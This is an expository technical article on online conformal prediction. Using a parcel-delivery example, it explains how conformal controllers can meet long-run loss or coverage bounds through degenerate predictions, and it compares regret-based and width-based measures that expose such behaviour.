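# How a learner can meet a long-run loss target by choosing easy or uninformative situations

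## What a long-run loss bound promises

In online learning, a branch of machine learning, a system makes decisions one after another and finds out after each one how well it did. A long-run loss bound is a guarantee that the system's average loss over all rounds so far stays below a level the user has chosen, plus an error that shrinks as the rounds go by. Some very simple algorithms carry this guarantee for any sequence of data, even one that an opponent picks to defeat them. Because the guarantee covers only the average loss, a system can satisfy it while doing its actual job badly or hardly at all.

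For example, a delivery company's app might give each customer a time window for a parcel. Each parcel is a round, and the decision is the window, say 14:00 to 16:00. The loss is 0 if the parcel arrives inside the window and 1 if it does not, though losses in between are also possible, such as 0.3 for a parcel ten minutes late. The target level is the average loss the company will accept, here 5%. The window is an example of a prediction set, a set of possible answers meant to contain the true one. Coverage is the share of rounds in which the set contains the true answer, so a 5% target for misses is a 95% target for coverage. In this example, the vans run from 8:00 to 20:00 and every parcel comes on the promised day, so a twelve-hour window can never miss.

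### The update and the average

The algorithm behind most of these guarantees is the conformal controller. It keeps a single number, the control value, which sets how bold the decisions are, and it changes that number after every round:

next control value = current control value + step size × (target − loss)

For the parcels, the control value is the number of minutes cut from the twelve-hour window. It starts at 600, which gives a two-hour window, and the step size is 2 minutes. After a parcel arrives in its window, the control value rises by 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, so the next window is six seconds narrower. After a miss, it falls by 2 × 0.95 = 1.9, so the next window is 114 seconds wider. Nineteen hits therefore offset one miss, which matches the 5% rate.

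The rule comes from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. They adapted conformal prediction, an older method that uses any model's past errors to build prediction sets, but whose guarantee requires that the order of the data carry no information. Their update drops that requirement. It adjusts the error rate for which the sets are built, rather than a width. *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (2022) extended the rule from misses to other losses. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, applied it directly to decisions, without prediction sets, and introduced the term "conformal controllers".

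The proof begins with bookkeeping. Write λ₁ for the first control value, λ_latest for the value after T rounds, η for the step size and ε for the target. Each round changes the control value by η × (ε − loss). Adding up all T changes gives

λ_latest − λ₁ = η × (T × ε − total loss)

and dividing by ηT and rearranging gives

average loss = ε + (λ₁ − λ_latest) / (η × T)

The identity involves no probability and no claim about how good the predictions are. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025) derives the same identity for gradient descent with a constant step size, of which this update is a special case.

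### Why the proof needs a safe action

The identity holds for any data, but it limits the average loss only if the control value cannot fall for ever. If a strike means that no parcel ever arrives, every window misses, however wide it is. The control value then drops by 0.95η per round, the fraction in the identity stays at 0.95, and the average loss is 100%. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026) gives a more abstract example, in which the loss has the same slope everywhere, so nothing ever pushes the value back.

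Once the control value in Gibbs and Candès's method passes a certain point, the method outputs an infinite prediction set. This set always contains the true outcome, so the loss is zero and the next update must move toward smaller sets.

Lekeufack and colleagues generalise this into a condition they call "eventually safe". It requires a control value λ_safe and a number of rounds K such that, if the control value stays at or below λ_safe for K rounds running, the average loss over those rounds is no higher than the target. The allowance of K rounds is for systems that need time to become cautious, such as a robot that cannot change course in a single time step. Now suppose the control value fell, for the first time, more than Kη below λ_safe. One round moves it by at most η, so it must already have spent K rounds below λ_safe. Over those K rounds the average loss was at most the target, which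 means the control value did not fall over them, and this contradicts the supposition. So λ_latest is never below λ_safe − Kη, and the identity becomes a bound:

average loss ≤ ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K) / T

For the parcels, λ_safe is 0 (the whole day), K is 1, and the error term is 301/T. The company's miss rate is therefore guaranteed to be at most about 8% after 10,000 parcels and 5.3% after 100,000. A step size of 20 minutes would shrink the 301 to 31, but every miss would then widen the next window by 19 minutes. Gibbs and Candès describe this trade-off between adapting quickly and fluctuating, and chose a step of 0.005 for their experiments on stock-market volatility. With that step and a 10% target, their formula gives an error term of 181/T. It would take more than seven years of trading days before the theorem guaranteed a miss rate within ten percentage points of the target.

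In practice, the method did much better than the worst case. Its coverage over two-year stretches stayed within the range expected by chance, while a fixed version, without the update, failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, in the 2008 crisis. The paper plots four stocks on which the fixed version clearly failed, but the adaptive version did well on all twelve stocks examined.

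A safe action always exists for prediction sets, since one can output every possible answer. For other decisions, Lekeufack and colleagues say, ensuring that one exists takes knowledge of the domain. In *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies*, Huriot and Sibai (2024) steer a robot among pedestrians, and they assume a limit on their trajectory predictor's errors to ensure that a cautious enough controller exists. Newer methods that aim to control the risk in each round make a similar assumption. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) assumes a known fallback policy whose risk is within the tolerance. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) also start from a safe policy and warn that too much conservatism discourages exploration.

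The action that completes the proof also lets the learner avoid the task. A company that promises "some time between 8:00 and 20:00" for every parcel has an average loss of zero, well below 5%, but its app is useless. This is a degenerate solution, meaning behaviour that satisfies the bound while giving the user little or nothing of what the system is for. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) describes the same problem in document retrieval, where a shortlist that contains the entire collection never omits the right document but doesn't reduce how much the user has to read.

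Gibbs and Candès's own guarantee is two-sided: the miss rate must converge to the target, not just stay below it. Always using whole-day windows would therefore violate the guarantee, but mixing them with empty windows in the right proportion would not. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes such a mixture as a deliberately useless baseline. In *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) note that long-run coverage does not by itself exclude "vacuous solutions".

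A conformal controller need not behave degenerately. The update makes the controller bolder whenever losses run below target, and with a good predictor the result can be both safe and useful. But the bound is the same whether or not the controller is useful, and Lekeufack and colleagues state that their framework provides "no guarantees on utility". They simulated a trading agent that could buy a stock, bet against it or do nothing, with a yearly loss limit of 25%. They gave it forecasts that were either slightly right on average (a correlation of 0.1 with the true returns) or slightly wrong (−0.05). The controller kept losses to the limit in both cases, but earned good returns only with the better forecasts.

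### Slack from easy rounds

An average over all rounds so far also lets good stretches offset bad ones. Suppose the first 900 parcels all arrive in their windows. A 5% target would have allowed the company 45 misses by then. If every later parcel misses its window, the average stays below 5% for another 47 parcels. It is 4.96% after 47 misses in 947 parcels, and the 48th miss raises it to 5.06%. The company can miss 47 parcels rather than 45 because the target also allows 5% of the additional parcels to miss. Liu calls the unused allowance the miscoverage slack, defined as the target times the number of rounds, minus the number of misses.

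In a conformal controller, the bookkeeping identity makes the rise in the control value since the start equal to the step size times the slack. Over the 900 good rounds, the parcel window therefore shrinks by 90 minutes, from two hours to thirty minutes. Then a bridge closes and every parcel runs three hours late. Over the next 47 misses the window widens by 89 minutes, to almost two hours, which is still far too narrow. The long-run miss rate still meets its target, even though customers have had 47 wrong windows in a row.

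Liang and colleagues describe the underlying problem as the difference between how far the average chance of a miss is from the target and how far each round's chance is from the target on average. If the target is 5% and the chance of a miss is 0% in the first 900 rounds and 100% in the next 47, the overall rate is within 0.04 percentage points of the target, but the individual rounds are off by about 9.5 points on average.

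A stricter bound can still allow long runs of misses. Liu studies a hard version in which the number of misses may never, at any round, exceed the target times the number of rounds, rounded down. Unused misses carry over, but future ones cannot be used early, so at a 5% target the first nineteen windows must each cover the whole day. The run of 47 misses after 900 hits satisfies this rule at every round. Liu notes that the constraint does not imply coverage over a rolling window.

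Enforcing a strict long-run bound can also make a learner do worse on stable data. Suppose traffic never changes and the company knows exactly which window gives a 5% chance of a miss. After 10,000 parcels, its count of misses will still vary by chance, by about 22 either side of the expected 500, and this variation grows with the square root of the number of rounds. A controller with a constant step size always keeps the count within a fixed distance of the target, so it must eventually widen windows after bad luck and narrow them after good luck, even though traffic hasn't changed. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that if the permitted error in the average shrinks no faster than 1/√T, an algorithm can meet the bound on every sequence and still do as well on stable data, up to a constant factor, as one that only has to learn the right window. If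 the error must shrink faster, every algorithm does worse than this, even one that knows the data's distribution.

### Three routes to 5%

Suppose half the parcels go to suburban houses, where deliveries fall outside a two-hour window 1% of the time, and half go to city-centre flats, where they do so 20% of the time. If the company acts on everything, giving every parcel a two-hour window, its average loss is 10.5%. Even if its forecasts never improve, so that both rates stay fixed, it can bring the average loss down to 5% in at least three ways.

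One way to lower the loss is to take the safe action more often. If the company gives a whole-day window to about 52% of parcels, regardless of address, it acts on the other 48% and its loss falls to 0.48 × 10.5%, or about 5%.

Another way to meet the target is to decline hard inputs. The app shows "no estimate available" for 55% of the city-centre parcels, and each of these counts as a round with no loss. The remaining hard parcels contribute 0.5 × 0.45 × 20% = 4.5% and the easy ones 0.5%, for an average loss of 5%. The answer rate, the share of inputs that the system answers, is then 72.5%. If the company instead averages only over the parcels it answers, it has to decline about 73% of the hard ones to report the same 5%.

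The third is to change which inputs arrive. If a surcharge drives away city-centre customers until the hard share drops from 50% to about 21%, the loss is 0.21 × 20% + 0.79 × 1%, which is again about 5%. The app gives everyone a two-hour window and never declines. The surcharge has changed the situation mix, the proportions of easy and hard situations that the system meets.

| Per 1,000 parcels | Hard parcels met | Two-hour windows given | Misses | Windows that held | Of these, hard parcels |
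|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on everything | 500 | 1,000 | 105 | 895 | 400 |
| Safe action for 52% | 500 | 476 | 50 | 426 | 190 |
| Decline 55% of the hard | 500 | 725 | 50 | 675 | 180 |
| Cut the hard share to 21% | 211 | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 168 |

The misses column is the same for all three routes, and a long-run loss bound constrains only that column. The changed mix looks best on most of the other columns, with an answer for every parcel and 95% of windows correct, but it gives the fewest city-centre customers a correct window. Each case in later sections follows one of these routes, or sometimes two.

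### Regret

Research on online learning usually measures external regret instead. This is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed choice, picked with hindsight and applied to the same sequence of situations. A learner does well by this standard if its regret per round shrinks towards zero.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a learner can have low regret without the balanced average behind the conformal guarantee, and can have the balanced average without low regret. Suppose the right answer is always zero and the loss is the distance from zero. Guesses that alternate between +1 and −1 balance perfectly, but each is wrong by 1, so regret never shrinks. Guesses that approach zero from above have vanishing regret, but they all err on the same side, so the errors never balance.

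Whether regret reveals a degenerate solution depends on what the loss counts. If it counts only misses, the best fixed choice for the parcels is the whole-day window, and a company that always gives it has no regret. In *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023) therefore compute regret with a loss that also penalizes sets wider than necessary.

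We can add a rough version of such a charge to the example by counting a miss as a loss of 1 and a whole-day window or a refusal as a loss of 0.15. Per 1,000 parcels of the original mix, acting on everything gives a loss of 105 and never acting gives 150. The company that gives whole-day windows at random has a loss of about 129, which is a regret of 24 relative to acting on everything. The company that declines hard parcels has a loss of 91, lower than either fixed choice, which is fair if 0.15 reflects the harm of a refusal to the customer. The company that drove its hard customers away has a loss of 50. Acting on everything would also give a loss of 50 on the parcels it still receives, so its regret is zero. Counting the lost customers requires comparing the company with another policy on the parcels that policy would have attracted, a comparison known as policy regret.

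## Prediction sets that alternate between everything and nothing

A predictor can have exactly 90% coverage without using any data. It outputs the full set of possible answers in nine rounds out of ten and the empty set in the tenth. At the parcel company, nine customers in a row would get the window 8:00 to 20:00 and the tenth would get no window. The full set always contains the answer and the empty set never does, so each block of ten rounds has exactly one miss, even if an opponent picks the data. After any number of rounds T, the number of misses differs from T/10 by less than one, so coverage is within 1/T of the target.

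Bhatnagar and colleagues describe a version of this alternating predictor that outputs all its full sets first. In *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, Tuo Liu, Edgar Dobriban and Francesco Orabona describe one that spreads them evenly, outputting 19 full sets in every 20 rounds for a 95% target.

Useful methods have weaker guarantees than this. For example, a conformal controller can adjust the radius, or half the width, of windows centred on a forecast. Bhatnagar and colleagues bound its coverage error over T rounds by (D + η)/(ηT), where D is the largest radius any round could need and η is the step size. The bound is 101/T for a step of D/100 and 1.1/T for a step of 10D.

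The large step looks better by this formula, but Liu, Dobriban and Orabona point out that it makes the method cycle through uninformative predictions. With a 10% target for misses and a step of 10D, a controller that starts at radius 0 misses unless the forecast is exactly right, and a miss raises the radius to 9D. Each hit then lowers the radius by D, so the next nine windows all cover the whole range and the radius returns to 0. Tuning the step size for the tightest coverage bound would therefore turn the controller into the alternating predictor.

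### Pinball loss

The usual loss that charges for excess width as well as for misses is pinball loss. Call the distance between the forecast and the outcome the true radius, since it is the smallest radius that would have covered the outcome. For a 90% coverage target, the loss is

0.9 × (true radius − radius) if the window is too narrow

0.1 × (radius − true radius) if the window is wide enough

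With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the fixed radius with the lowest total loss is the one that covers 90% of rounds. Widening every window slightly raises the loss by 0.1 per unit in each covered round and lowers it by 0.9 per unit in each missed round, and the two balance when there are nine covered rounds for every missed one. The controller's update is gradient descent on this loss, whose slope is 0.1 after a hit and −0.9 after a miss. For other targets, the target miss rate α replaces 0.1 and 1 − α replaces 0.9.

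Bhatnagar and colleagues use pinball loss to show what is wrong with the alternating predictor. Suppose the largest possible radius is 1 and the true radius is always 1/2. In the parcel example, a radius of 1 could represent six hours, with a forecast of 14:00 every day and every parcel arriving at either 11:00 or 17:00. A full window is too wide by 1/2 and has a loss of 0.05. An empty window, treated as radius 0, is too narrow by 1/2 and has a loss of 0.45. The predictor gives full windows in 90% of rounds and empty ones in 10%, so its average loss is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.09 a round. A fixed radius of 1/2 would have no loss, so the predictor's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, reaching 90 after 1,000 rounds and 900 after 10,000.

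The penalty in this example is α(1 − α)D per round, so it is smaller for stricter targets, falling from 0.0475 for 95% coverage to 0.0099 for 99%.

The result also depends heavily on the data. If the true radii are unrelated to the predictor's cycle, its average loss is always 0.09, because a larger true radius reduces the loss from full windows and increases the loss from empty ones by the same amount overall. Its average regret is 0.09 minus the average loss of the best fixed radius, and that loss can be close to 0.09. Suppose 90% of parcels arrive within four minutes of the forecast (a true radius of 0.01) and the other 10% arrive at one end of the day (a true radius of 1). A fixed radius of 0.01 gives 90% coverage with windows about seven minutes wide. Each miss adds a loss of 0.9 × 0.99, so the average loss is 0.0891 a round, and no fixed radius does better. The alternating predictor's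 regret is then 0.0009 a round, even though its windows are all either twelve hours long or empty. Its pinball regret still grows with time, but so slowly that a company would need a very long record to notice.

### Low regret with the wrong coverage

A learner can also have the reverse problem, low regret with the wrong coverage. Low regret does not ensure what Angelopoulos and colleagues call gradient equilibrium, in which the average slope of the loss at the learner's choices tends to zero. With squared error, this means that predictions are neither too high nor too low on average. With pinball loss, it means that coverage tends to the target. The alternating predictor satisfies it perfectly, since nine slopes of 0.1 and one of −0.9 add up to zero. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for any data that vary, some sequence of predictions has zero regret under squared error but a bias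 that never goes away.

Liu, Dobriban and Orabona adapt one of their examples to coverage. The true radius is always S, and the learner uses S + 1/√t in round t. With a 90% target, the loss in round t is 0.1/√t, so the total over T rounds is at most 0.2√T. Over 10,000 rounds, that is at most 20, or 0.002 a round. Yet every window contains the answer, so coverage stays at 100% instead of approaching 90%.

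This failure would not trouble a customer, because the windows are nearly ideal and miss too rarely rather than too often. A learner that uses S − 1/√t would trouble the customer, because every one of its windows misses, even though its regret is at most 1.8√T and so also vanishes per round.

*The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) gives a more extreme example. The coverage target is 50%, so the loss is half the distance between the chosen and the true radius. The true radius alternates between 0.5 and 1, and the learner chooses 0.4 and 0.9 in turn. Its radius is always too small, so its coverage is zero. But it loses only 0.05 a round, while the best fixed radius loses 0.125, so its regret is negative. The learner's loss is lower because its radius rises and falls with the true one, which a fixed radius cannot do.

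A learner can do the same thing with random data if, for example, each input is of type A or B with equal probability, the type determines whether the true radius is 0.5 or 1, and the learner sees the type. But Ramalingam and colleagues prove that low regret gives coverage if the learner sees no input features and the true radii are independent draws from one sufficiently smooth distribution. The learner then has no clue to the next outcome when it chooses its radius.

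Liu, Dobriban and Orabona prove that, for independent draws from a distribution whose density is at least κ, the expected squared distance between the learner's average radius and the ideal radius is at most 2/κ times the regret per round. But the average radius can be misleading. If true radii are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ideal radius for 90% coverage is 0.9, which is also the alternating predictor's average radius. The difference does show up in the predictor's regret, which is 0.045 per round, and in its average squared distance from the ideal radius in individual rounds, which is 0.09. The theorem's assumption of low regret is therefore more informative than its conclusion that the average radius converges.

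### Linearized regret

Since neither ordinary regret nor coverage implies the other, several researchers have looked for a stronger condition that gives both. Liu, Dobriban and Orabona use linearized regret, which replaces each round's loss with a straight line that touches it at the learner's choice. Against a comparison radius u, it is

linearized regret = sum over rounds of slope × (radius − u)

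Pinball loss never lies below these lines, so linearized regret is at least as large as ordinary regret. In the example of the radius that is always slightly too large, the slope is 0.1 in every round. Each round therefore adds more than 0.01 to the linearized regret against u = S − 0.1, so the total grows in proportion to time even though ordinary regret doesn't.

Low linearized regret implies coverage. The regret equals the total of slope × radius, minus u times the total slope. The first term cannot be lower than −(1 − α) times the sum of the true radii. If hits and misses were out of proportion, the total slope would be far from zero, and a large enough u of the right sign would make the regret very large. A learner that keeps the regret low even against very large u must therefore have the right proportion of misses. The theorem turns any bound on linearized regret into a bound on the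 coverage error, and the proof allows the true radii to grow over time as long as they grow no faster than some power of t.

The alternating predictor's slopes balance, so u drops out of the formula. Its linearized regret is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09 per round, all of it from the full windows. This holds for any data, including the parcels that mostly arrive within four minutes of the forecast. On the parcel data, the fixed radius of 0.01 has a linearized regret of zero, so the measure clearly separates two predictors with nearly the same ordinary regret. Whenever coverage is exactly on target, linearized regret per round equals α(1 − α) times the difference between the average radius in covered rounds and the average radius in missed rounds. It is high for a method that gets its coverage by switching between wide windows that hold the outcome and narrow ones that miss it.

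The paper also proposes an algorithm, UP-OCP, that keeps linearized regret low without a step size. It treats choosing the radius as investing in two imaginary stocks, one that pays after a miss and one that pays after a hit, and applies a known investment strategy with strong worst-case guarantees.

### Swap regret and coverage at each radius

Ramalingam and colleagues instead check coverage separately for each radius the learner uses. A learner has threshold-calibrated coverage if its windows contain the outcome in about 90% of the rounds in which it chose radius 0.2, about 90% of those in which it chose 0.3, and so on. The alternating predictor fails this test because it has 100% coverage at one radius and 0% at the other.

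The matching form of regret is swap regret, which compares the learner's loss with the loss it would have had under the best rule of the form "whenever you chose this radius, use that one instead". In the example with zero coverage, replacing 0.4 with 0.5 and 0.9 with 1 removes the whole loss, so the swap regret is 0.05 a round. In the example with a constant true radius of 1/2, replacing both of the alternating predictor's radii with 1/2 reduces the loss by 0.09 a round.

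The paper proves that, under smoothness assumptions, low swap regret and threshold-calibrated coverage imply each other. It assumes that, among the rounds in which the learner chose a given radius, the true radii are neither bunched in a narrow range nor absent from a wide one. The mostly punctual parcels violate both conditions. Replacing the full window with a radius of 0.01 does not reduce the average loss for these parcels, and the alternating predictor's swap regret is only 0.0009 a round, even though its coverage at each radius is just as wrong as before. For such data, checking coverage is safer than checking swap regret. Even for smooth data, the bound on the coverage error includes terms that do not shrink with time. These terms depend on how concentrated the true radii are and how finely the learner can adjust its radius.

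The equivalence extends to coverage within named groups of inputs, a requirement that raises separate questions when a system's mix of cases changes.

### Regret on every interval

All of these measures can still miss a bad stretch if they are computed only over the whole record. Bhatnagar and colleagues give the example of a true radius that is 1 in the first half of the rounds and 100 in the second. With a 90% target, the best fixed radius over the whole period is 100. A learner that always uses it has no regret over that period, even though its windows are a hundred times too wide in the first half. Its regret over the first half alone is 9.9 per round.

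Their algorithm, SAOCP, is therefore designed for low regret on every interval. It runs many copies of a simple learner, each active for a limited period, and combines their radii with weights based on recent performance. The worst-case guarantee is loose. Regret on an interval of k rounds is at most 15D√(k(log T + 1)). For a 90% target, this bound divided by k falls below the alternating predictor's 0.09D a round only on intervals of at least about 385,000 rounds.

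The experiments are more encouraging. On 4,227 daily time series, with forecasts from a tree-based model and a 90% target, a standard method that uses past errors without adapting to change reached 76.9% coverage. SAOCP reached 86.9% with narrower intervals, whose median width was 0.162 against 0.184 when each series was scaled to run from 0 to 1. In the worst 20 consecutive rounds, coverage was off target by an average of 21 percentage points for SAOCP and 47 for the standard method.

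The alternating predictor would beat both on this last figure. Any 20 consecutive rounds contain exactly two empty sets, so its local coverage is always on target. A well-calibrated predictor's misses are partly random, so they sometimes cluster. Very regular coverage over short windows is therefore not evidence that a method is useful, and it has to be reported with regret or width.

### The chance of a miss in each round

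Liang and colleagues define a measure called training-conditional regret, which adds up the absolute differences between each round's chance of a miss and the target. Each chance is calculated from everything known when the learner chose the set. For the alternating predictor, the difference is 0.1 in the 90% of rounds with a full set and 0.9 in the 10% with an empty set, so the average is 0.18 a round. They prove that this average is at least α, or 0.1 here, for a predictor of this kind.

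The probability must also be calculated given any random choices the algorithm has already made. Otherwise, a predictor could toss a weighted coin each round to choose between the full set and the empty set, and before the toss its chance of covering the answer would be exactly 90%.

Unlike pinball regret, this score is 0.18 wherever the true radii lie. But it is defined only if each outcome has a probability, and Liang and colleagues assume that the data are independent from round to round, though the distribution may change. The score is also hard to measure in practice, because a real stream gives only one outcome per round. In their simulations, they knew the distribution, so they could draw 500 fresh samples at every time step to estimate the chance of coverage.

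Those simulations ran for 10,000 steps and compared Gibbs and Candès's method with a new algorithm, DriftOCP, which monitors recent coverage and starts a new estimate when that coverage strays too far from the target. The older method accumulated regret even when nothing changed if its step size was large, and it lagged behind sudden changes if its step size was small. DriftOCP avoided both problems without using advance information about when changes would occur.

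A set can score well on training-conditional regret and still be useless. Liang and colleagues divide the range of possible answers into many equal strips and keep the first 90% of each. In the parcel example, the customer would be told "between 8:00 and 20:00, but not in the last minute of any ten". If the distribution of arrival times is reasonably smooth and the strips are thin enough, about 90% of parcels will arrive in the permitted minutes. The chance of a miss is then close to its target in every round without any learning, but the customer still has to stay home all day.

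The lower bounds apply only to sets made of a limited number of intervals. This restriction excludes thin strips but still allows wide intervals. In a second set of simulations, DriftOCP produced much wider intervals when paired with a baseline that ignored the input features than when paired with a regression model that kept updating.

### Width and coverage in the 2026 experiments

Liu, Dobriban and Orabona call coverage alone "a meaningless metric" and judge methods by width and coverage together. They leave the alternating predictor, their useless baseline, out of their results tables. The table gives their results for the share price of American Express from 2008 to 2018, with a 95% target. The last row is for the alternating predictor and follows from its construction, with the full set treated as infinitely wide.

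| Method | Coverage | Longest run of misses | Average width | Median width | 90th percentile of width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UP-OCP | 93.2% | 4 | 14.8 | 11.5 | 32.3 |
| KT (an earlier betting method) | 92.0% | 15 | 16.9 | 12.9 | 32.5 |
| SF-OGD (gradient descent, tuned in hindsight) | 94.8% | 3 | 16.4 | 13.8 | 32.3 |
| DtACI (mixes several step sizes) | 95.6% | 6 | infinite | 12.6 | infinite |
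| Alternating predictor | 95.0% | 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

The alternating predictor would be the best method in the table by coverage and runs of misses. DtACI, an extension of Gibbs and Candès's method, is partly degenerate in the same way. At least 10% of its sets are infinite. On a synthetic stream with a rising trend, at least a quarter are infinite, and coverage is 96.3%. DtACI's median width on the American Express data is close to that of the other methods, so reporting only coverage and median width would not show the problem.

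UP-OCP has the smallest average width, partly because it covers less. Its miss rate is 6.8%, over a third more than the target allows, though the paper considers this shortfall in coverage unimportant in practice. For a fairer comparison, the paper also repeats the test with 50 different targets and plots average width against the coverage achieved. On the American Express data, UP-OCP has the narrowest sets at every coverage level between 75% and 95%. On one synthetic stream without a trend, however, a controller tuned in hindsight had narrower sets than UP-OCP, with an average width of 566 against 592 at nearly the same coverage.

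### Validity and efficiency as separate aims

Defenders of coverage guarantees can reply that the field deliberately separated validity (correct coverage) from efficiency (small sets). Validity can be guaranteed for any data and any forecasting model, while efficiency depends on how good the model is. On this view, wide sets accurately reflect the uncertainty when forecasts are poor. Liang and colleagues criticise long-run coverage as a measure, but they attribute its popularity to the wish to avoid assumptions about the data. Liu, Dobriban and Orabona note that there is no well-defined best width when an opponent chooses the data, because the outcomes need not have anything in common. Angelopoulos and colleagues argue for aiming directly at properties such as coverage, since it is often unclear how regret relates to what users want.

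This reply is right about absolute size, since no algorithm can guarantee two-hour windows if nobody can predict the traffic. But regret against the best fixed radius is well defined for every sequence, even one an opponent chooses, and a method can have both low regret and correct coverage. Bhatnagar and colleagues show this for Gibbs and Candès's update when true radii are bounded. With a step size of about D/√T, regret grows only with √T, and the coverage error is at most about one percentage point after 10,000 rounds. The huge step size has a much stronger coverage guarantee, 1.1/T, but it produces useless windows. A theorem about coverage alone therefore guarantees less than is possible without assumptions about probability, and DtACI's infinite sets show that the difference matters for methods people have proposed.

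Separating coverage from set size is also easier to defend in a proof than in an evaluation. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) makes small average set size a second aim, to rule out a learner that always returns every label. Guaranteeing small sets is harder than guaranteeing coverage and usually requires giving something up. Measuring set size requires no assumptions, however, because a company can compute the average width of its windows from the same log that records its misses. For the alternating predictor with a 90% target, that average would be 10.8 of a possible 12 hours.

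## Requiring small prediction sets as well as coverage

One way to exclude useless windows is to guarantee their width as well as their coverage. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (Srinivas, 2025) does this for outcomes between 0 and 1, where the learner gives an interval before seeing each outcome. For the parcel company, 0 is 8:00 and 1 is 20:00, and a window can lie anywhere in the day, not only around a forecast.

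The learner's interval widths are compared with the width of the best fixed interval, which is the narrowest single interval that, in hindsight, contains the outcome in at least a fraction 1 − α of the rounds, where α is the target miss rate. The learner's competitive ratio is its average interval width divided by the width of the best fixed interval, and the aim is to keep this ratio at or below a chosen factor μ on every sequence. If 95% of parcels arrive between 13:50 and 14:10, the best fixed interval is at most 20 minutes wide. The alternating predictor's average width is 11.4 hours, so its competitive ratio is at least 34.

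The learner also needs a minimum width, w, and only has to compete with intervals at least that wide. Without this minimum, an opponent could keep changing the scale of the outcomes and force any number of misses.

### Keeping an interval until it fails

Srinivas uses one algorithm for both stable and arbitrary data, with different settings. Before each round, it does the following:

1. It computes the current interval's error rate over all past rounds, including those before the interval came into use.
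2. If that rate is within an allowance, it uses the interval again.
3. If not, it finds the narrowest interval whose past error rate is within the allowance. It stretches this interval around its centre to μ times its width (or to μ times w, if the interval is narrower than w) and uses the result from then on.

The first setting is for exchangeable data, meaning data for which every order is equally likely, such as independent draws from one distribution. Here μ is 1, so nothing is stretched, and the allowance exceeds α by a small amount that shrinks as data accumulate. The expected width of the widest interval is then at most 1/T² more than the width of the best fixed interval or w, whichever is larger. Expected coverage falls short of 1 − α by at most a constant times √(log T / T). The theorem does not specify the constant. If it were 1, the shortfall would be at most about 3 percentage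 points for 10,000 rounds and 0.4 for a million.

Coverage can fall short even when the learner has seen nearly all the data. Suppose 90% of a company's parcels arrive at 14:00, 5% at 8:00 and 5% at 20:00, in random order. The windows 8:00–14:00 and 14:00–20:00 are equally wide and each covers 95% of parcels. Suppose also that the company always picks the window that has covered more parcels so far. If the last parcel comes at 8:00, the company has seen one fewer parcel at 8:00 than at 20:00, so it picks the afternoon window and misses. It likewise misses if the last parcel comes at 20:00, so its chance of missing the last parcel is 10% instead of 5%. Srinivas proves that there cannot be many such rounds.

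For arbitrary data, the allowance in round t is αT/t, so an interval qualifies until it has missed more than αT outcomes in total. With a 5% target and 10,000 parcels, the limit is 500 misses. The best fixed interval misses at most αT outcomes over the whole record, so it qualifies in every round. The narrowest qualifying interval is therefore never wider than the best fixed one, and the stretched version is at most μ times as wide as the best fixed one (again counting anything narrower than w as w).

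The number of misses depends on how often the algorithm replaces its interval, since each one can miss at most αT + 1 outcomes while in use. After the first 2αT + 1 rounds, any two qualifying intervals must overlap, because together they can have missed at most 2αT of those outcomes. When an interval fails, its replacement must therefore overlap the old interval as it was before stretching, but also extend beyond the stretched version. It has to span one of the added margins, which makes it at least (μ − 1)/2 times as wide as the old unstretched interval. If μ is above 3, widths grow by a constant factor with each replacement, and they can do so only a limited number of times between w and 1. Total misses are therefore at most of order

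αT × log(1/w) / log μ

If μ = 5 and the smallest width is 2⁻¹⁰, which is 42 seconds of the parcel company's day, the factor is 6.93/1.61, or about 4.3. A 5% target would then become a miss rate of about 21.5% if the hidden constant were 1, but the constant in the proof is larger. With μ = 5, the width at least doubles with each replacement, so there can be 11 replacements after the first 1,001 parcels. If the company misses all 1,001, and each of the 12 windows it uses afterwards misses 501, it misses 7,013 parcels out of 10,000. Raising μ to 33 lowers the factor to 2.0 and the number of misses to about 3,000, but the windows may then be 33 times as wide as the best fixed one.

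The algorithm must know T, w and the range of possible outcomes in advance. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* describes the known range as an assumption that often fails in practice.

### Why small sets cost coverage on arbitrary data

A better algorithm could not avoid the extra misses. Suppose parcel arrivals are centred on 14:00. The first 500 are spread over 7 minutes, and the spread may then grow tenfold every 500 parcels, first to 72 minutes and then to the whole day. After any of these stages, every later parcel may instead arrive within the same 43-second window.

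If the spread collapses after the second stage, a 7-minute window covers every parcel outside that stage, so all of the best fixed window's allowed 5% of misses can fall within it. To cover half of that stage's parcels, the company would have needed windows about 36 minutes wide, five times the best fixed width. But during the stage, the company cannot tell whether the spread is about to collapse or grow. To keep every window below five times the best fixed width, it must therefore miss more than half of the parcels in each stage. If all three stages occur, it misses more than 750 parcels, when the target allows 500.

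Only three tenfold steps fit between w and the whole day, and the ratio of logarithms in the bound comes from counting these steps. Srinivas's general version applies to randomised algorithms, to sets that are not intervals, and to opponents who fix the data in advance. The upper and lower bounds agree on how misses grow with w and μ, but in this example the upper bound is 7,013 misses and the lower bound is 750.

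The lower bound is also weaker if only the average width has to stay within the factor, since a wide stage that lasts 5% of the rounds adds less to the average. The denominator becomes log μ + log(1/α). With the parcel company's numbers, the explicit bound is then below the 500 misses the target already allows.

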